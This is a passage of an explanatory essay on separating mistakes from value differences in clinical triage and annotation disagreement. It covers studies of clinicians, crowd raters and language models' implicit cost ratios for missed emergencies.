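Clinicians often lack such figures. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* found that surveyed practitioners overestimated the probability of disease. After a positive test, 78.2% would treat a patient for cardiac ischemia (poor blood supply to the heart) and 71.0% would treat a urinary infection, although the true chance of disease was 11% or less. Treating at a risk of 11% looks like strong caution, with a k of at least 8. But if the practitioners believed the risk was 50%, a k of 1 would justify the same treatment.

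The test assumes that clinicians act on the probability they state, but some may not. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* reports that general practitioners often misjudged the probability but still managed the cases as guidelines recommend. They may have recognised a familiar type of patient and known how to manage it. If Clark works this way, she could accept the 10% figure and keep her old answer out of habit, and an evaluator would wrongly attribute that answer to her values.

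The effect of training is harder to interpret because a course can teach values along with facts. US guidelines on moving injured patients to trauma centres aim to transfer 95% of the seriously injured, even if up to half of all transferred patients have minor injuries. A course based on these guidelines could change Brown's decisions to match them even if he had made no mistake. Improvement after training is good evidence of error only when people were already trying to follow the rule the course explains. This was true of the ambulance workers who took the two-hour START lesson.

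### Asking for reasons

People's reasons can reveal mistakes that their answers alone don't show. If Clark says she chose "not urgent" because the heart tracing was normal, and it wasn't, she will probably withdraw her answer when someone points this out.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of error on this kind of withdrawal. Four people relabelled 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, the dataset that Elangovan and colleagues used, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason for it.

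| Labels kept | Reasons upheld | Krippendorff's alpha | Different labels per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those whose authors upheld their reasons | 89% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those whose reasons most colleagues upheld | 83% | 0.69 | 1.28 |

Mistakes thus caused a good part of the disagreement, but far from all of it. The rise to 0.69 is weaker evidence of mistakes than the rise to 0.50, because deleting labels that colleagues reject will usually increase agreement whether or not they were mistaken.

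Even when annotators reject their own earlier reasons, it can be unclear whether the original label was an error. One pair consisted of the statements that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents and that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator called this a contradiction but later rejected her own reason, while two of her three colleagues accepted it. She may have noticed a mistake, or the other reasons on the screen may have persuaded her to give up a defensible reading.

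*EVADE* (2025) uses reasons written by a language model to look for errors. This is cheaper and can flag labels worth checking, but only the original rater can say whether she would withdraw a label.

Asking for reasons works less well with AI systems. Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked four language models how they would weigh different diagnostic errors, then estimated the weights that best explained the models' actual choices. All the models struggled to describe the weights behind their decisions.

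### Letting raters discuss

Discussion can bring out overlooked facts, but people may also give way to a majority or a senior colleague. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tried to find out which happens. They asked online workers to judge whether product reviews were sarcastic and whether sentences stated that a person had lived or died in a place. The second task had official guidelines and, for 25 sentences, known answers.

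The workers discussed their disagreements in small groups, usually two against one, in a written chat under invented names. Each then privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable". On the sentences with known answers, workers were more accurate after discussion. Workers who only reconsidered their answers, or who saw how others had voted but couldn't discuss it, showed no detectable improvement. These comparison groups had just 24 and 26 people, but the result suggests that workers corrected mistakes because of the arguments rather than because they saw what the majority thought.

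The evidence against conformity is weaker. Groups that began split two to one all settled on the majority's label about half the time, which Schaekermann and colleagues interpret as a sign that their method discouraged groupthink. But the other half includes groups that never agreed. If most groups that did agree chose the majority's label, some members may still have conformed. A better test would compare how often correct minorities won with how often incorrect majorities did. The researchers have published their data, so others could make this comparison.

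Workers also received a bonus when their whole group chose the expert answer, which gave them a reason to converge. Allowing "irresolvable" as an expert answer reduced that incentive but may not have removed it.

Groups of workers agreed less often when members attributed their disagreement to a subjective case, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. This fits the idea that discussion resolves mistakes more easily than differences of judgement. But the workers gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to settle it.

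In a hospital, an evaluator could ask for private answers straight after a discussion and again some weeks later. Brown's new answer should last if the discussion revealed a fact he had overlooked, but he may return to his old one if he had only deferred to Adams.

### Checking against outcomes

Comparing risk estimates with outcomes can show whose are better. If a clinician's estimates are accurate, about 10% of the patients they give a 10% risk should turn out to need emergency care. This check is less reliable when treatment changes the outcome, as the simulated tourniquet did. Outcomes can't determine what k should be, because that depends on how much a missed emergency matters rather than how often one occurs.

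Outcomes can show that an apparent difference in values is a difference in skill. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research describes a study by David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu of more than four million potential pneumonia cases, in which some radiologists diagnosed pneumonia much more often than others. Chan reports in *Selection with Skills* that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also had a higher rate of missed disease among the patients they cleared. If they had simply been more cautious, they should have missed fewer cases. Differences in skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

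Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* explains that radiologists consider a missed diagnosis worse than an unnecessary treatment, so the less skilled diagnose more patients. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia and two radiologists both have a k of 20, so by the threshold formula each diagnoses any patient whose risk is above 4.8%. The skilled one can separate the X-rays into a group with a 1% risk and a group with a 70% risk, and diagnoses only the second group, about 13% of patients. The other can't tell the X-rays apart, so must assign everyone a 10% risk and diagnoses them all. Judged by their decisions alone, the second radiologist seems to care far more about missing pneumonia, even though both have the same values.

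### Looking for a stable weighting

A further test is whether one set of priorities explains a person's choices across many cases. VALUEPRISM does this with four ethical principles. In *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage* (2012), Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues separated skill from readiness to act. They gave 168 US emergency physicians 30 written trauma cases, half of which met the guidelines for transfer to a trauma centre, and calculated two numbers for each physician:

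skill = ln(odds of transferring a serious case) − ln(odds of transferring a minor case)

reluctance = −ln(odds of transferring a minor case)

Three invented physicians show what the numbers capture.

| Physician | Serious cases transferred | Minor cases transferred | Skill | Reluctance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans | 60% | 20% | 1.79 | 1.39 |
| Ford | 80% | 40% | 1.79 | 0.41 |
| Grant | 60% | 40% | 0.81 | 0.41 |

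Evans and Ford distinguish serious from minor injuries equally well, but Ford transfers patients more readily. Grant transfers as many serious cases as Evans but twice as many minor ones, so greater caution can't explain the difference between Grant and Evans.

The real physicians varied significantly in both skill and reluctance to transfer patients, so neither poor judgement nor a high threshold for transfer alone explains why so many seriously injured patients are not transferred. However, the scoring was strict, and physicians most often failed a serious case by ordering more scans before arranging the transfer. Some who seemed reluctant to transfer may only have wanted the scans done first.

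Reluctance also differs from k because it combines a physician's values with her beliefs about risk. To separate the two, researchers have to ask her for a risk estimate as well as a decision.

### Recovering the cost ratio from language models

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, did this with six language models, each at three levels of reasoning effort. They used cases that physicians had written for an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had recognised only 48% of clear emergencies. In one query, a model estimated the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In a separate query, it decided whether the patient should go to the emergency department. The researchers found the threshold that best reproduced each model's decisions from its own probabilities and converted it into a cost ratio:

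k = (1 − threshold) / threshold

For most models and instructions, referring every patient above a single threshold reproduced 80% to 100% of the decisions. With no instructions about priorities, the models behaved as if missed emergencies were worse than false alarms, but k varied widely between models and between reasoning levels. A hospital that installs one of these models without setting a priority therefore accepts the model's default k.

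The researchers then told the models how much worse a missed emergency was, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. With reasoning, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed these instructions closely over most of the range. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but too little, and the smallest models without reasoning hardly changed.

This can also show why a model under-triages. All the models were good at ranking patients by risk. On the main set of 576 cases, 64 of them clear emergencies, each model gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95% of the time. The researchers conclude that an implicit preference against referring patients caused much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage, and that a lack of medical knowledge was not the main cause.

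Their own results suggest that the threshold was only part of the problem. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the service, to treat missed emergencies as five or ten times worse, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. Lowering a threshold normally adds false alarms, so the instruction may also have made the model apply its risk estimates more consistently. The service also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. No single value of k can explain that gap. The researchers couldn't examine the service directly because that version is no longer available.

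The recovered ratios also depend on how well the stated probabilities match the true risk, and most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. Suppose a model refers patients when it puts their risk at 30% or more, but only 10% of the patients it rates at 30% are emergencies. The method gives a k of 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.3, but based on the true risk, the model acts as if k were 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. The researchers suggest that a hospital could review a modest number of its own cases and choose the threshold that works best for its preferred ratio. That would correct the model's decisions, but it wouldn't show whether the original problem was in its estimates or its priorities.

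The same procedure would work with clinicians. A nurse could estimate the risk for a set of patients in one session and assign triage levels in another. An evaluator could then check whether her disagreements with colleagues came from estimating risk differently or from assigning different triage levels to the same risk.

### Removing disagreement or keeping it

People who collect labels disagree about what to do when raters differ. Some treat the differences as noise and try to remove as many as possible, with clear instructions beforehand and adjudication (a discussion or a deciding vote) afterwards. Others keep the differences as information.

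The best argument for removing disagreement is that a lot of it comes from mistakes the raters themselves would want to correct. In the VariErr experiment, 37.6% of the sentence pairs had at least one label that failed review by the raters who had assigned it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, point out that inattention, unclear guidelines and error cause disagreement even in simple tasks. They recommend pilot studies, practice rounds and short sessions. A triage system that learned to reproduce misread pulses as a legitimate minority view would be dangerous. Clearer definitions can also reduce disagreement. Lists of minor and fatal injuries brought two Iranian nurses' SALT tags much closer together.

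On the other side, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) describe "perspectivist" approaches, which treat disagreement between annotators as valuable information. The best evidence for these approaches is that disagreement remains after attempts to remove it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues cite ChaosNLI, which collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The disagreement persisted for most of the items. In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' own study, annotators also continued to support different labels after withdrawing the ones they considered mistaken.

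Forcing agreement can also make labels worse. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television. Their coders agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of comic home recordings, in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coders' agreement showed that they had followed the rules, but it did not show that viewers would have accepted the result.

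Both bodies of evidence can be right because they concern different kinds of judgement. Kraus and Kroll distinguish tasks with one observable answer, tasks where people look for a pattern that guidelines can largely define, and tasks that draw on personal experience and beliefs. They would remove disagreement from the first kind of task and preserve much of it in the last. But a single triage decision can involve all three. For example, a responder counts a casualty's breaths, judges whether an injury is minor, and decides how small a chance of survival justifies letting someone wait.

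It therefore makes more sense to handle each part of the decision separately than to apply one policy to the whole label. Evaluators can correct the breathing count, use training and discussion to improve the judgement of the injury, and record the range of views on the last question. A hospital may still need everyone to act on the same k, and it can write one into its protocol. The nurses will then agree more often, but this doesn't mean that those who would have chosen a different k were wrong.

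### Prejudices that look like values

A prejudice can be stable, and a model of a clinician's choices will give it a weight like any other consideration. In the study of 168 physicians, the odds of transfer were 1.73 times as high for penetrating injuries, such as stab wounds, as for blunt ones, even though the penetrating cases were no more likely to meet the guidelines. The physicians' decisions alone can't show whether they overestimated the danger of these wounds or had some other reason to transfer the patients.

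Asking for risk estimates helps here, especially if researchers also change one detail in otherwise identical notes, as the Bordeaux audit did with patients' sex. Suppose a nurse calls a man urgent but not a woman with the same symptoms, and sex makes no medical difference to their condition. If the nurse uses a k of 9 for both patients, which gives a threshold of 10%, but puts the man's risk at 12% and the woman's at 8%, the problem is a false belief about risk that better evidence could correct. If she puts both risks at 12% but uses a k of 9 for the man and 5 for the woman, she is treating a missed emergency in a woman as less serious.

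A further test is to show the clinician the two sets of notes side by side. If she is dismayed and changes her answer, the original answer was an error. If she defends it, the difference is a value disagreement in the sense used here, and no further facts about the patients will remove it. That doesn't entitle her to have an AI system copy her answer. The tests identify why people disagree, but a hospital still has to decide which values are acceptable in triage.

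### Values that look like noise

A weakly held value can be almost impossible to detect in one person's answers. Suppose a nurse choosing between two otherwise equal patients gives priority to the one in more pain 55% of the time. Two of her answers to the same question will match 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% if she chose at random. It would take about 400 answers for her preference to be two standard errors above chance.

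Even with enough answers, her choices about pain could have two explanations. When two patients differ only in pain, the Bradley–Terry model from the kidney experiments, with the amount of noise written out, becomes:

ln(chance of choosing the patient in more pain / chance of choosing the other) = weight of pain / noise

For a 55–45 split, the left side is 0.2. A weight of 0.2 with noise of 1 fits this value, and would mean that she hardly cares about pain. A weight of 2 with noise of 10 fits it too, and would mean that she cares about pain but answers carelessly. Yamin, Tang and colleagues explain that only the relative weights can be recovered from choices like these.

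Her other answers can show whether she gives pain little weight or answers carelessly. If she gives priority to the patient in greater danger 95% of the time, the same calculation gives danger a weight of 2.9. She is evidently paying attention, and pain counts about a fifteenth as much as danger in her decisions. If she chooses the patient in greater danger only 55% of the time, she is probably answering all the questions carelessly. This comparison assumes that she takes the same care over both kinds of question.

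Pooling answers can also reveal a value that is too weak to see in any individual's answers. If 400 nurses each choose the patient in more pain 55% of the time, one answer from each is enough to show the preference, although every nurse would look inconsistent when retested. An evaluator who discarded inconsistent raters would discard all 400 and miss the preference.

### Protocols and full beds

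The number k depends on a clinician's circumstances as well as her values. When a department has free beds, a false alarm takes some staff time and leads to a wasted visit. When only one bed is left, it may also delay someone who needs that bed. If this makes a false alarm four times as bad, a k of 20 falls to 5, and the threshold rises from 4.8% to 16.7%. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues accept that different trade-offs may be reasonable for a crowded urban department and a remote clinic.

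Local arrangements seem to affect real decisions. Among the 168 physicians, those at hospitals without links to a trauma centre were more reluctant to transfer patients. They may have valued transfer less or found it harder to arrange.

A later experiment tested whether a physician's reluctance carries over from one setting to another. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (Mohan, Switzer and colleagues, 2026) compared 38 physicians' choices in an online simulation with the same physicians' records of real patients. Median reluctance was 0.47 in the simulation and 3.38 in practice.

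The physicians' values need not have changed. Half of the trauma cases in the simulation were severe, compared with roughly 1.5% of the injured patients a typical physician saw at work. When severe injuries are that rare, a doubtful case is much less likely to be severe, so a physician with the same k should transfer fewer doubtful cases.

This could explain why reluctance rose overall, but the physicians who were most reluctant in the simulation should still have been the most reluctant at work. The correlation between reluctance in the two settings was only 0.22 (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.51), though with 38 physicians, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Transfers were also easier to arrange in the simulation than in real life, so the physicians' records may partly reflect practical obstacles. Either way, an evaluator who measures a physician's threshold in a simulation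 shouldn't assume that it is a personal value she would apply everywhere.

The direct test is to change the circumstances and keep the patient the same. An evaluator could ask Brown, who chose "not urgent" with a k of 5, to judge the same notes again, this time telling him that the department has plenty of free beds. If he now chooses "urgent", he and Adams may never have disagreed about values. Whether his first answer was a mistake depends on whether the rules he was meant to follow allow him to consider shortages, as they do in mass-casualty triage but not under the ESI. The same method works for protocols. If two nurses from different hospitals agree once they both use the same protocol, their original answers reflected their employers' rules more than their own judgement.
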